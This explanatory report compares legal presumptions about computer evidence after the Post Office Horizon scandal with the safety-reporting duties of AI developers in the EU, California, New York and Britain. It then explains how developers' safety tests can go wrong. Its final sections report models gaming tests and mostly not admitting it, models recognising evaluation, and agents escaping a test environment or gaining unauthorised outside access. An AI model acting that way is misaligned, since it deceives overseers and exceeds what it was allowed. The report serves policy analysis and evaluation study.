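Supporters of reform in England have argued in the House of Lords that stricter rules in other countries have not stopped the courts there from functioning. This limited claim is true. American federal courts have required authentication for decades, and Indian courts require certificates for electronic records. England's own courts operated under section 69 for about fourteen years.

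But these examples do not show that rigorous proof would place little burden on the courts. Posting an AirTag to a relative can be enough to meet the American standard, and an Indian party can fill in a form. Germany saves time in court by requiring approval and calibration beforehand. Testing the claim properly would require figures on court time from each country, and the Law Commission's example of one long trial is no substitute. The comparison does answer the more extreme fear that requiring any proof at all would paralyse the courts. How burdensome a demanding test would be remains uncertain, and Utah may provide some early evidence.

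| Rule | Who bears the initial burden | What discharges it | Opponent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: computer presumption | Party disputing the computer | Evidence that it may not have worked | Ordinary disclosure |
| US: Rules 901(b)(9) and 902(13) | Party offering the output | Evidence or a certificate sufficient for a reasonable jury to find it authentic | Record and certificate under Rule 902(13); otherwise ordinary disclosure |
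| US: Rule 702 and draft Rule 707 | Party offering the output | Four reliability requirements, each more likely than not | Case by case; *Pickett* ordered access to source code in New Jersey |
| Australia: section 146 | Party offering the output | A reasonable basis for finding that such devices ordinarily produce the outcome | Reasonable requests to examine or test the document or thing |
| Australia: section 147 | Party offering the output | A business record from a device used in the business | As under section 146 |
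| Canada: section 31.3 | Party offering the record | Evidence of proper operation, or proof that the opponent or an independent business kept the record | Prosecution disclosure; a court application for records held by others |
| India: section 63 | Party offering the record | A certificate signed by the person in charge and an expert | Certificate and hash value; no right under section 63 to examine the system |
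| Germany: standardised measurement | Authority relying on the reading | An approved, calibrated device and correct use | Relevant existing data, including raw measurements, on timely request |

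## What should replace the presumption, and what has England changed so far?

Parliament has not removed the presumption that computers work. In February and March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to abolish it, but withdrew both. The justice minister preferred to deal with the problem through court procedure rules. The first draft of those rules concerns hearsay, which covers only some of the ways a system like Horizon can produce a wrong figure.

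Few people in these debates defended the presumption as it stands. Participants disagreed about what should trigger a duty to support computer evidence and how much a prosecutor should then have to produce.

### Bringing back section 69

The simplest proposal is to restore the old law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to do this on 11 February 2026 with Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters as MPs, also signed it, as did Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on technology regulation. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the legal charity JUSTICE, presented the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon scandal and against unreliable AI evidence.

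In the shop case, the prosecution would have had to call a witness or produce a certificate about the accounting system before the jury saw the £12,000 figure, even if the manager had not questioned it. According to the explanatory statement in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of the hardware and software.

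The old section 69 did not demand that much in practice. In *Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted the testimony of a store detective who knew how the tills operated. If Parliament restored the same wording, courts would probably interpret it the same way, and the company could call a manager who had used the system for years without trouble. It could also sign a certificate in standard wording, as Fujitsu's staff did even when no law required it. The defence would at least have a named person to cross-examine, but that person might know nothing about faults in other branches.

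### Disclosure in two stages

In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and several colleagues proposed a two-stage alternative. In the first stage, the party relying on a computer hands over a standard set of records about it, including known bugs, audit logs and security records. The second stage applies only if those records give reason to doubt the evidence, and it requires that party to show that the evidence is reliable despite the problems.

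Suppose the supplier's list of known bugs includes one that counts a delivery twice if the shop's connection drops at the wrong moment. The manager would receive the list at the start. Her lawyer could then ask whether the connection had dropped that week, and the company would have to show that the bug had not caused the £3,000 shortfall. If the list contained nothing relevant and the other records were in order, the case could go ahead without a long argument about computers.

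Under ordinary disclosure, by contrast, somebody on the prosecution side decides what is relevant, and the defence has to know enough to challenge that decision. A rule explicitly requiring disclosure of the bug list would have made it harder for the Post Office to leave out Horizon's Known Error Log. Someone would have had to claim that no such log existed, which is riskier than deciding it was irrelevant. The Post Office might still have withheld the log, given how far its managers went to avoid an investigation, but a judge can easily notice when a document required by the rules is missing.

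Bohm and colleagues (2022) argued that such records cost little to produce because every professionally managed system already has them. That is convincing when the alleged victim runs the system, as the Post Office did, but less so when the police rely on a telephone company's records, because neither the police nor the defendant has the company's bug list. The company would have to supply the same records in case after case, so it would make sense for it to keep one statement up to date and for courts to ask for more only if someone disputed the evidence.

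The scheme also cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found. To find one, the defence may need the detailed transaction data or access to the system itself.

### Assurance and a code of practice

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, says courts should not assume that a computer was operating correctly. It wants operators to show in advance that their systems are sound, through "assurance, regular review, and disclosure of the technical standards" that the system applies. For AI, it wants an additional layer of certification against internationally recognised standards. Lord Russell of Liverpool read extracts from the Law Society's response to the government's call for evidence in the February debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). BCS, the professional body for IT, has also called for assurance in place of the presumption.

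In a trial, the prosecution would produce evidence that a competent assessor had examined the system and say when it was last reviewed. One assessment could serve thousands of cases, much as Germany's approval of a speed camera does. But an assessment covers the system in general, not the specific figure the jury has to judge, and a software update can make it out of date. If the court treated the assessment as conclusive, the manager would be in much the same position as under the presumption. The assessment would be more useful as a condition for admitting the computer evidence, with the manager still free to demand the records behind the disputed figure.

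Stephen Mason, the lawyer who disputes that the old cases ever covered software, favours a code of practice for computer evidence. English criminal procedure already uses codes to regulate searches and police interviews. Courts take breaches of these codes into account, but a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence. The new code could require investigators to obtain the detailed audit data before anyone brings a charge.

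A code could therefore help defendants such as Josephine Hamilton, whose cases never reach a jury. But the Post Office's investigators already had a duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry, and nobody enforced it, so someone outside the organisation would need to enforce a code.

### When the output is a probability

PROBabLE Futures, a research project on the use of AI in policing and the courts, argues for stricter rules for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A facial recognition system, for instance, scores how similar two faces are, and its operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. The system can work as designed and still pick out the wrong person.

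Suppose a shop's camera compares 10,000 customers with a list of known thieves and wrongly matches 1 in 1,000, or about ten people. If only five people on the list came in and the camera recognised all of them, two-thirds of the matches would be wrong even though nothing had malfunctioned. In the February debate, one peer described people being accused in shops after a system had apparently confused them with someone on a watch list.

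Neither the presumption nor section 69 deals with this problem, because both concern whether the computer was working properly. A court would need to know how often the system makes mistakes with similar images and similar people, and what score the operator accepted as a match. There is a good case for requiring this information whenever a prosecutor relies on such a match, even if the defence has not found a fault.

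### The objection from volume

Baroness Levitt, a former judge and prosecutor, replied to the February debate as justice minister. She accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but objected that Amendment 61 covered too much. Computer evidence now includes text messages, emails, social media posts, GP records, bank records, printouts from the driver licensing agency and criminal records from the Police National Computer. If prosecutors had to prove that every system behind them was working, she said, the criminal courts could come to a standstill.

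One assault case might include the victim's messages to a friend, a hospital record, a doorbell video and the defendant's previous convictions. The prosecutor might need evidence about four separate systems, which would waste everyone's time if the only dispute was whether the defendant acted in self-defence.

Kidron reminded the House that Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, had raised this objection to a similar proposal in April 2024, and that his Labour successor, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, had repeated it in almost the same words that December. Kidron argued that if computer evidence was so pervasive, it should not be allowed to "remain above the law".

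Kidron is right that the amount of computer evidence cannot justify assuming it is correct, because the more convictions depend on it, the more people a wrong assumption can harm. But her reply does not say who would check all those records. The best answer to Levitt is that most of them need no checking, because nobody disputes them. The number of records is a strong objection to section 69, which applied even when nobody challenged the document, but a much weaker one to a duty that begins when the defendant disputes a particular record.

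Sir Peter Fraser, the judge who exposed Horizon's faults in *Bates*, has reportedly urged caution about reform too. But Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the House in February that he saw no reason for reform of computer evidence to take years, since courts had quickly issued practice directions when lawyers began to cite cases invented by AI. The comparison is imperfect, because checking an accounting system takes far longer than the few minutes a judge needs to find out whether a case exists.

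### Cases that rest solely or mainly on a computer

Levitt suggested a narrower reform, for cases in which a conviction rests "solely or mainly" on computer evidence. It would cover a theft charge based on a reported shortfall but not most text messages or medical records. The Court of Appeal drew a similar distinction in 2021, when it upheld the three convictions in which Horizon's reliability had not been essential. So judges can apply such a test, at least when reviewing past convictions.

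It is harder to apply before a trial. A false shortfall tends to produce other evidence that looks incriminating. Seema Misra admitted false accounting, and other sub-postmasters borrowed money or declared cash they did not have. A prosecutor could point to the admission, the debts and the signed accounts, and argue that the case did not rest mainly on the computer. But without the shortfall, none of that evidence would suggest theft.

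English judges have also faced this difficulty with witness statements. The European Court of Human Rights had held that a conviction could not rest solely or decisively on a statement from a witness the defence had no chance to question. In *R v Horncastle* (2009), the UK Supreme Court declined to follow that rule strictly, partly because trial judges would find it hard to say in advance which evidence was decisive.

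A better test would be whether the defendant disputes the computer's output and the prosecution's case would be materially weaker without it. This would cover Misra's case whatever other evidence the prosecution had, and would still exclude the undisputed text message.

### Generated or merely recorded

In its call for evidence, which ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025, the UK government had proposed a different limit on reform. The reform would cover evidence "generated by software" and exclude evidence that a device had merely captured or recorded. The covered evidence included output from accounting programs such as Horizon and from automated fraud detection, as well as reports compiled from entries in devices such as the handheld ones hospitals use to log contact with patients. The excluded evidence included emails, text messages, photographs, video, breathalyser readouts and reports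 of data extracted from mobile phones.

The distinction makes sense for a text message. The phone stores words that a person wrote, and the usual question is who wrote them. The Horizon software, by contrast, created the cash balance by calculating it.

But a breathalyser readout is in the wrong group. Software calculates the alcohol reading, rather than copying it from somewhere or storing what someone typed, so by the government's own definition a reform should cover it.

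Officers can check breath testers on a known sample, which is still a good reason to treat them differently. That reason doesn't depend on whether the number was generated or recorded. It would also apply to any other device that someone had checked against a known answer at the time, but not to a breath tester that had missed its checks.

The wording could also work against defendants. A company might argue that its accounting system only recorded sales and deliveries that staff entered, and so fell outside the reform. Phone extraction reports are also hard to classify, because one report may contain both messages the software copied, which are recorded, and deleted files it reconstructed or locations it inferred, which are newly generated. A definition based on whether anyone can independently check the output would fit these cases better, though judges would have to apply it device by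 device.

### Amendment 21

The government promised to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence. In February 2026, ten months after the call closed, Levitt said officials were still evaluating the responses and the Law Society's idea of assurance was among the options. She blamed the delay on how much legislation was going through the House. Beamish said he was sick of reviews and consultations. Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 61 but asked for a solution by the Bill's next stage.

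She returned on 10 March with Amendment 21, a more carefully designed proposal. It would have abolished the presumption expressly, and it gave three routes by which computer evidence could be admissible:

- Nobody challenges it.
- In the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, and to set out what judges should consider when assessing its reliability and weight.

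This largely answered the objection about volume. The court would admit the messages and medical records in an ordinary assault case by the first route, and a pointless challenge to an official record would fail under the second. In the shop case, the manager disputes the figure, so the prosecution would probably need the third. The judge would have to be "reasonably satisfied" that the figure was reliable, which sounds less strict than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that section 69 required of prosecutors.

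The second route would not help the manager if a judge thought that a reasonable challenge had to identify a specific fault. Some judges may also be unwilling to listen. Beamish had given the example of June Tooby, a sub-postmaster from County Durham who used the earlier Capture software. Tooby represented herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong, but according to Beamish, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

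The first route is also weak because a defendant who believes, as many sub-postmasters did, that nobody else is having trouble may not challenge the figure, and the court would then admit it unchecked. Combining Amendment 21 with the first stage of Marshall's scheme would help, because defendants would see the list of known bugs before deciding whether to dispute the evidence. Parallel Parliament records that Kidron raised this problem in the March debate, when she asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

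Lord Keen of Elie, speaking for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear. The Liberal Democrats also backed the amendment, and Chakrabarti might well have won a vote. But Arbuthnot told the House that, after meeting Levitt, he thought she was determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. "Maybe that is right," he said, though Parallel Parliament also records him asking that the rules cover the admissibility of computer evidence as well as hearsay. He complained that the plan left the presumption in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix". Chakrabarti said much would depend on the detail of the rules, and withdrew the amendment.

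Winning the vote might not have changed the law, because the government could have used its majority in the Commons to remove the clause. By withdrawing, the peers kept the minister's cooperation but gave up their best chance of forcing a decision. The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 that spring.

### What the procedure rules can do

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of judges, lawyers and others involved in criminal justice, writes the Criminal Procedure Rules. Computer evidence was not on its agenda when it met ten days after the March debate. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* cover the subject under a heading about hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish, in every case involving a computer's output, that the computer worked. They then approved draft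 rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

The draft was meant to promote compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which cover business records and information that people supply to machines. Better compliance could help the shop manager. If a rule made the prosecution identify which parts of the £12,000 figure depended on staff entries, and say how it would prove each one, somebody might discover that an assistant had entered a delivery twice.

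It would help much less if the staff had entered everything correctly and the software had made the mistake. Proving that sub-postmasters had counted their cash accurately would not have revealed the receipts and payments bug in Horizon Online. The draft may have covered somewhat more than hearsay, since it also concerned direct evidence from computers. But rules that only enforce sections 117 and 129 cannot require anyone to prove that the software worked.

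Procedure rules can also change only some of the law. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules "could not determine the admissibility of expert evidence", which was a matter for the common law. The computer presumption is a common-law rule too, so the same reasoning suggests that the committee cannot abolish it. The committee could probably still make other changes, such as setting a deadline for challenges or requiring prosecutors to say early on who ran the system and what fault records exist. If a prosecutor ignored such a rule, a judge could take that into account. But if neither side produced any evidence about the computer, the court would still presume that it had worked.

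The next set of rules did not include the draft. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, amended 15 parts of the Criminal Procedure Rules but left Part 20, on hearsay, unchanged. Most of the changes took effect on 5 October.

One of those changes does affect private prosecutors, as the Post Office once was. Private prosecutors who claim their costs from public funds must now say whether they asked a public authority to take the case and, if not, why. A court could learn from the answer that nobody independent had considered the evidence before the prosecution began. The answer would not show whether the computer had worked, and prosecutors who do not claim costs from public funds do not have to give one.

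## What must AI developers tell regulators about their models' safety?

The European Union requires frontier developers to record how they tested a model and what they found. Its officials can demand those records, test the model themselves and fine a company that misleads them. California makes large developers publish safety documents, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Regulators in these jurisdictions do not have to accept a developer's results as correct, but they often have little other evidence because models do not need their approval before release.

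Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The testers give up too easily when the model refuses to answer, so the developer wrongly concludes that the model could not help and releases it. The laws where the developer does business determine what it has to hand over and who might discover the mistake.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

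Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. It is reasonable for the presumption to work against the developer, who knows how much computing it used and has the best evidence about what the model can do.

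### Presumption of conformity

EU product law often relies on harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers.

The presumption concerns the developer's conduct. If a standard specified how hard testers must try to get past a model's refusals, and the developer had tried that hard, the Commission would presume that it had tested properly, but would not have to presume that the model was harmless. People could still confuse the two in practice, because a developer that carefully followed a weak standard would look compliant while its model remained dangerous. But a developer must follow the standard to benefit from this presumption, whereas the English computer presumption requires nothing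 of whoever ran the computer.

Until a standard is published, the Act lets developers "rely on" an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission published one in July 2025 and has since confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign and follow the code face less paperwork than those that prove compliance in other ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter.

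A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The developer therefore bears the initial burden whichever route it takes, but the Code makes that burden easier to meet. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the Commission has promised in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while companies that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Signing shows that a company has agreed to hand over a good deal of evidence, but not that its tests were good.

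### What goes into a Model Report

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk. The company with the virus test would have to include all the relevant results and explain how its testers ran the test, scored it and tried to draw out the model's abilities. The test went wrong in how they tried to draw out those abilities.

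Under the Code, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially affect the assessment of a risk. If the testers had given up too early in a tenth of their attempts, five random samples would miss the problem about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad attempt, and someone would still have to recognise it as bad. The Code lets the office ask for more samples.

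The developer must also use the report to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and to explain what would make that justification fail. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests understated what the model can do. These requirements put the burden of argument on the developer, but the developer also sets the criteria for an acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. The Code forbids it to proceed unless it decides that the risks are acceptable, but does not require it to wait for the AI Office to agree.

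The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the company's reasons for proceeding, but it can leave out the full test results. The office may therefore read the argument that a model is safe up to three weeks before it sees those results, while the public is already using the model.

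A signatory may have to report again if problems arise later. It has two days to report that its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must eventually supply an analysis of the cause, and must keep its records for at least five years. It may also have to revise the Model Report after a near miss. Unlike the disclosure that sub-postmasters relied on, these duties apply even if nobody outside the company knows what to ask for. They still depend on the company noticing the problem and reporting it honestly.

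### Who can question the results

Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. Under the Code, they need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. An independent scientist who suspects that the virus test was too easy may therefore be unable to see how the developer ran it.

A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain formally to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint must give reasons and enough information for officials to assess it. That could be hard for a company that sees only the model's answers. But the company does not have to prove its case, because the Commission can investigate. This puts it in a much better position than the sub-postmasters were in.

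People who work with a developer can also report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same document describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

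Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, officials can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the officials were testing. By contrast, Corey Pickett, the New Jersey murder defendant, needed an appeal court's order just to inspect the source code of a DNA program.

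### What the Commission has to prove

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information counts as a breach. The developer can read the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them.

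A false result is therefore not enough for a fine. In the virus example, the Commission would need to show that the testers were careless or knew their conclusion was unsound. If competent testers elsewhere would also have given up, the developer probably does not deserve a fine, even though its model is dangerous.

Stopping a model can require less proof than fining its developer. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning the evidence would establish the breach if nobody answered it. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The lower standard makes sense for a temporary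 ban because the Commission can lift the ban if it was a mistake. Officials still have to find some evidence before they can impose a ban or a fine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate the most dangerous models. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and could probably use its other powers to make the developer reduce the risk. But Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission order a developer to repeat a bad test.

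### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

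Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that developers should "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. So the office does not seem to be taking developers at their word, at least once something has visibly gone wrong.

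Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. If the exclusion applies, the Commission could have trouble questioning a developer about an accident that happened during safety testing.

### California

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The framework explains how the company manages catastrophic risks, and the transparency report, published with a new model, summarises the company's risk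 assessments and their results.

Anyone can read these documents, so outside scientists can challenge them more easily than they could a confidential report in Brussels. But the documents contain much less detail, and companies can withhold trade secrets. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the final law does not. SB 53 does protect employees who report safety violations, and they may be the most likely to know that a published summary is wrong.

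The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, a small sum for a leading developer.

The Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove that the company broke the law. In the virus example, that means showing that the published conclusion was materially false or misleading, even though the best evidence is in the developer's test logs. The developer could reply that it honestly and reasonably believed its testers. The wording of the exemption leaves unclear whether the developer has to prove this or the state has to disprove it, and the answer could decide the case.

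Another California bill, SB 813, would have brought the state closer to a real presumption in developers' favour. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. Private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself if someone sued over harm the model had caused. The injured person might then have had to show that the developer was careless despite a certificate based on tests that person had never seen. Certification is a better basis for presuming care than no check, but its value would depend on how closely the certifier had examined the model and who paid the certifier. The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025, the year it passed SB 53.

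### New York and the threat of federal preemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the core transparency requirements remained largely intact, but whether a company counts as a large developer now depends on its revenue instead of the computing power it uses.

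The main difference from California is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules. Developers will report safety incidents to the department. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will enforce some duties and the Attorney General will enforce others. The state will still have to prove a breach, but a specialist office could use its rules to ask developers for better evidence. How much it asks for will probably matter more than the differences between the two statutes.

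Both laws are politically vulnerable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A presidential order alone cannot preempt, or override, state law. That requires an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law. Hochul signed New York's final version three months after the order.

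### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute specifically on frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and assess their models' risks, but no regulator can fine them for breaking that promise. The government's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement. A developer that gave the institute a false result might breach a contract or a general law against deception, but would not break any rule specific to AI safety.

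| Regime | What the developer provides | Who can question it | If it is false | Who must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Test records on request, and a Model Report from signatories of the Code | The AI Office, which can act on complaints and alerts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible restriction or recall | The Commission, for a fine; developers outside the Code must first show how they comply |
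| California | Published framework and transparency reports; incident reports to the state | The Attorney General; anyone can read the published documents | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | The Attorney General |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Similar documents and incident reports | A new state office and the Attorney General | State enforcement action | The state |
| UK | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No penalty specific to AI | No statutory duty to breach |

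### Legal presumption and practical reliance

One way to identify a presumption is to ask what happens when nobody produces evidence. In an English criminal trial, the court must then assume that the computer worked. If nobody produces evidence against a developer's virus test, the model stays on the market, but the AI Office can still doubt the result and ask for proof. No statute in the table takes away that freedom. Under the Code, authorities will presume that a duty has been met in some cases, but this presumption concerns how a company divides responsibility for risk among its managers, not what its tests found.

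The immediate effect on the public is much the same, because people use the model while the doubt remains unresolved. The causes differ, however, since no clause created the AI Office's reliance on developers. Parliament could therefore abolish the computer presumption with one clause, as Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment would have done, but a clause would not end the AI Office's reliance.

Europe's main shortage is staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In May 2026, Christoph described that unit as small and said even fewer independent evaluators were qualified to test frontier models. The chairs expected the strictest duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. California's problem is access. Its officials can read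 what a company publishes, but SB 53 gives them no routine right to test the model.

The Commission can't avoid relying on developers' reports to some extent. Tax authorities accept most returns without an audit because the people who file them know that they could be audited and that lying carries heavy penalties. The Commission could similarly check a few Model Reports thoroughly and fine companies that mislead it. This would deter dishonest reports better than it would prevent honest mistakes, since a developer that doesn't know its virus test was too easy won't know there is a problem to report.

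Britain has nearly the opposite problem from the EU. The drafting chairs advised the Commission to copy the recruitment methods of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also noted that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". Its staff may be able to tell that a virus test was too easy, but they cannot make the developer run a better one or delay the release.

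## How can a developer's own safety test give the wrong answer?

A developer can honestly report that its model failed a dangerous task even though the model was capable of it. The testers may have given up too soon or scored its answers wrongly, and the developer may release a different version from the one they tested. Many recent models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes it hard to know whether they would behave the same way in ordinary use.

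In the virus example, mistakes could have crept in at any stage between designing the test and publishing the conclusion.

### How hard the testers try

Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

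If the model's true success rate was 3 in 10, a tester who made one attempt had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and a tester who made three had a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing it fail every time. Ten failures out of ten would still be compatible with a success rate as high as about 26%, by the calculation behind the 3/n bound. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could keep trying until it succeeded.

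The result of a safety test also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving. A claim that a model "could not" do something therefore means little unless the developer also says how many attempts and how much computing the test allowed.

The refusals in the virus example showed that the model would not help when asked in that way, but not that it lacked the knowledge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI switches off some safety filters when it tests for dangerous abilities because it wants to know what the model can do.

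### Questions the model has seen before

A model's training data may have included the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to 30 of the 100, chosen at random. It would score about 58 by recalling those 30 answers and solving 40% of the other 70.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. A test of conduct can make the model look safer than it is. If the training data included the test's scenarios and the desired responses, the model could behave well in those scenarios but badly in slightly different ones.

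A developer can cause a similar problem without copying any questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns, without estimating the size of the effect, that models can fit too closely to the formats and subjects popular on a public leaderboard.

Sometimes the model finds the test's answers itself. In one Anthropic test, Mythos Preview had to build a forecasting program. The model found the data the grader would use and trained the program on it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing).

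### Scoring the answers

In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make some training code run faster. It moved the work into a part of the program that the timer did not cover, so the score improved even though the code ran no faster.

Cheating on tests seems to be common among AI models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating usually inflates a capability score, but it can also hide an ability, because a model that takes a shortcut never shows whether it could have done the task properly. Anthropic checks its test transcripts for such problems, but this works only if the checker recognises the cheating.

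Safety tests increasingly use another AI model as the checker. In 2026, AISI studied the behaviour of several Anthropic and OpenAI models. It used Anthropic's Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but a blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected every figure in the study.

### The version under test

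In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. The released version was different from the one OpenAI had announced. Epoch said OpenAI might also have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from the change of version.

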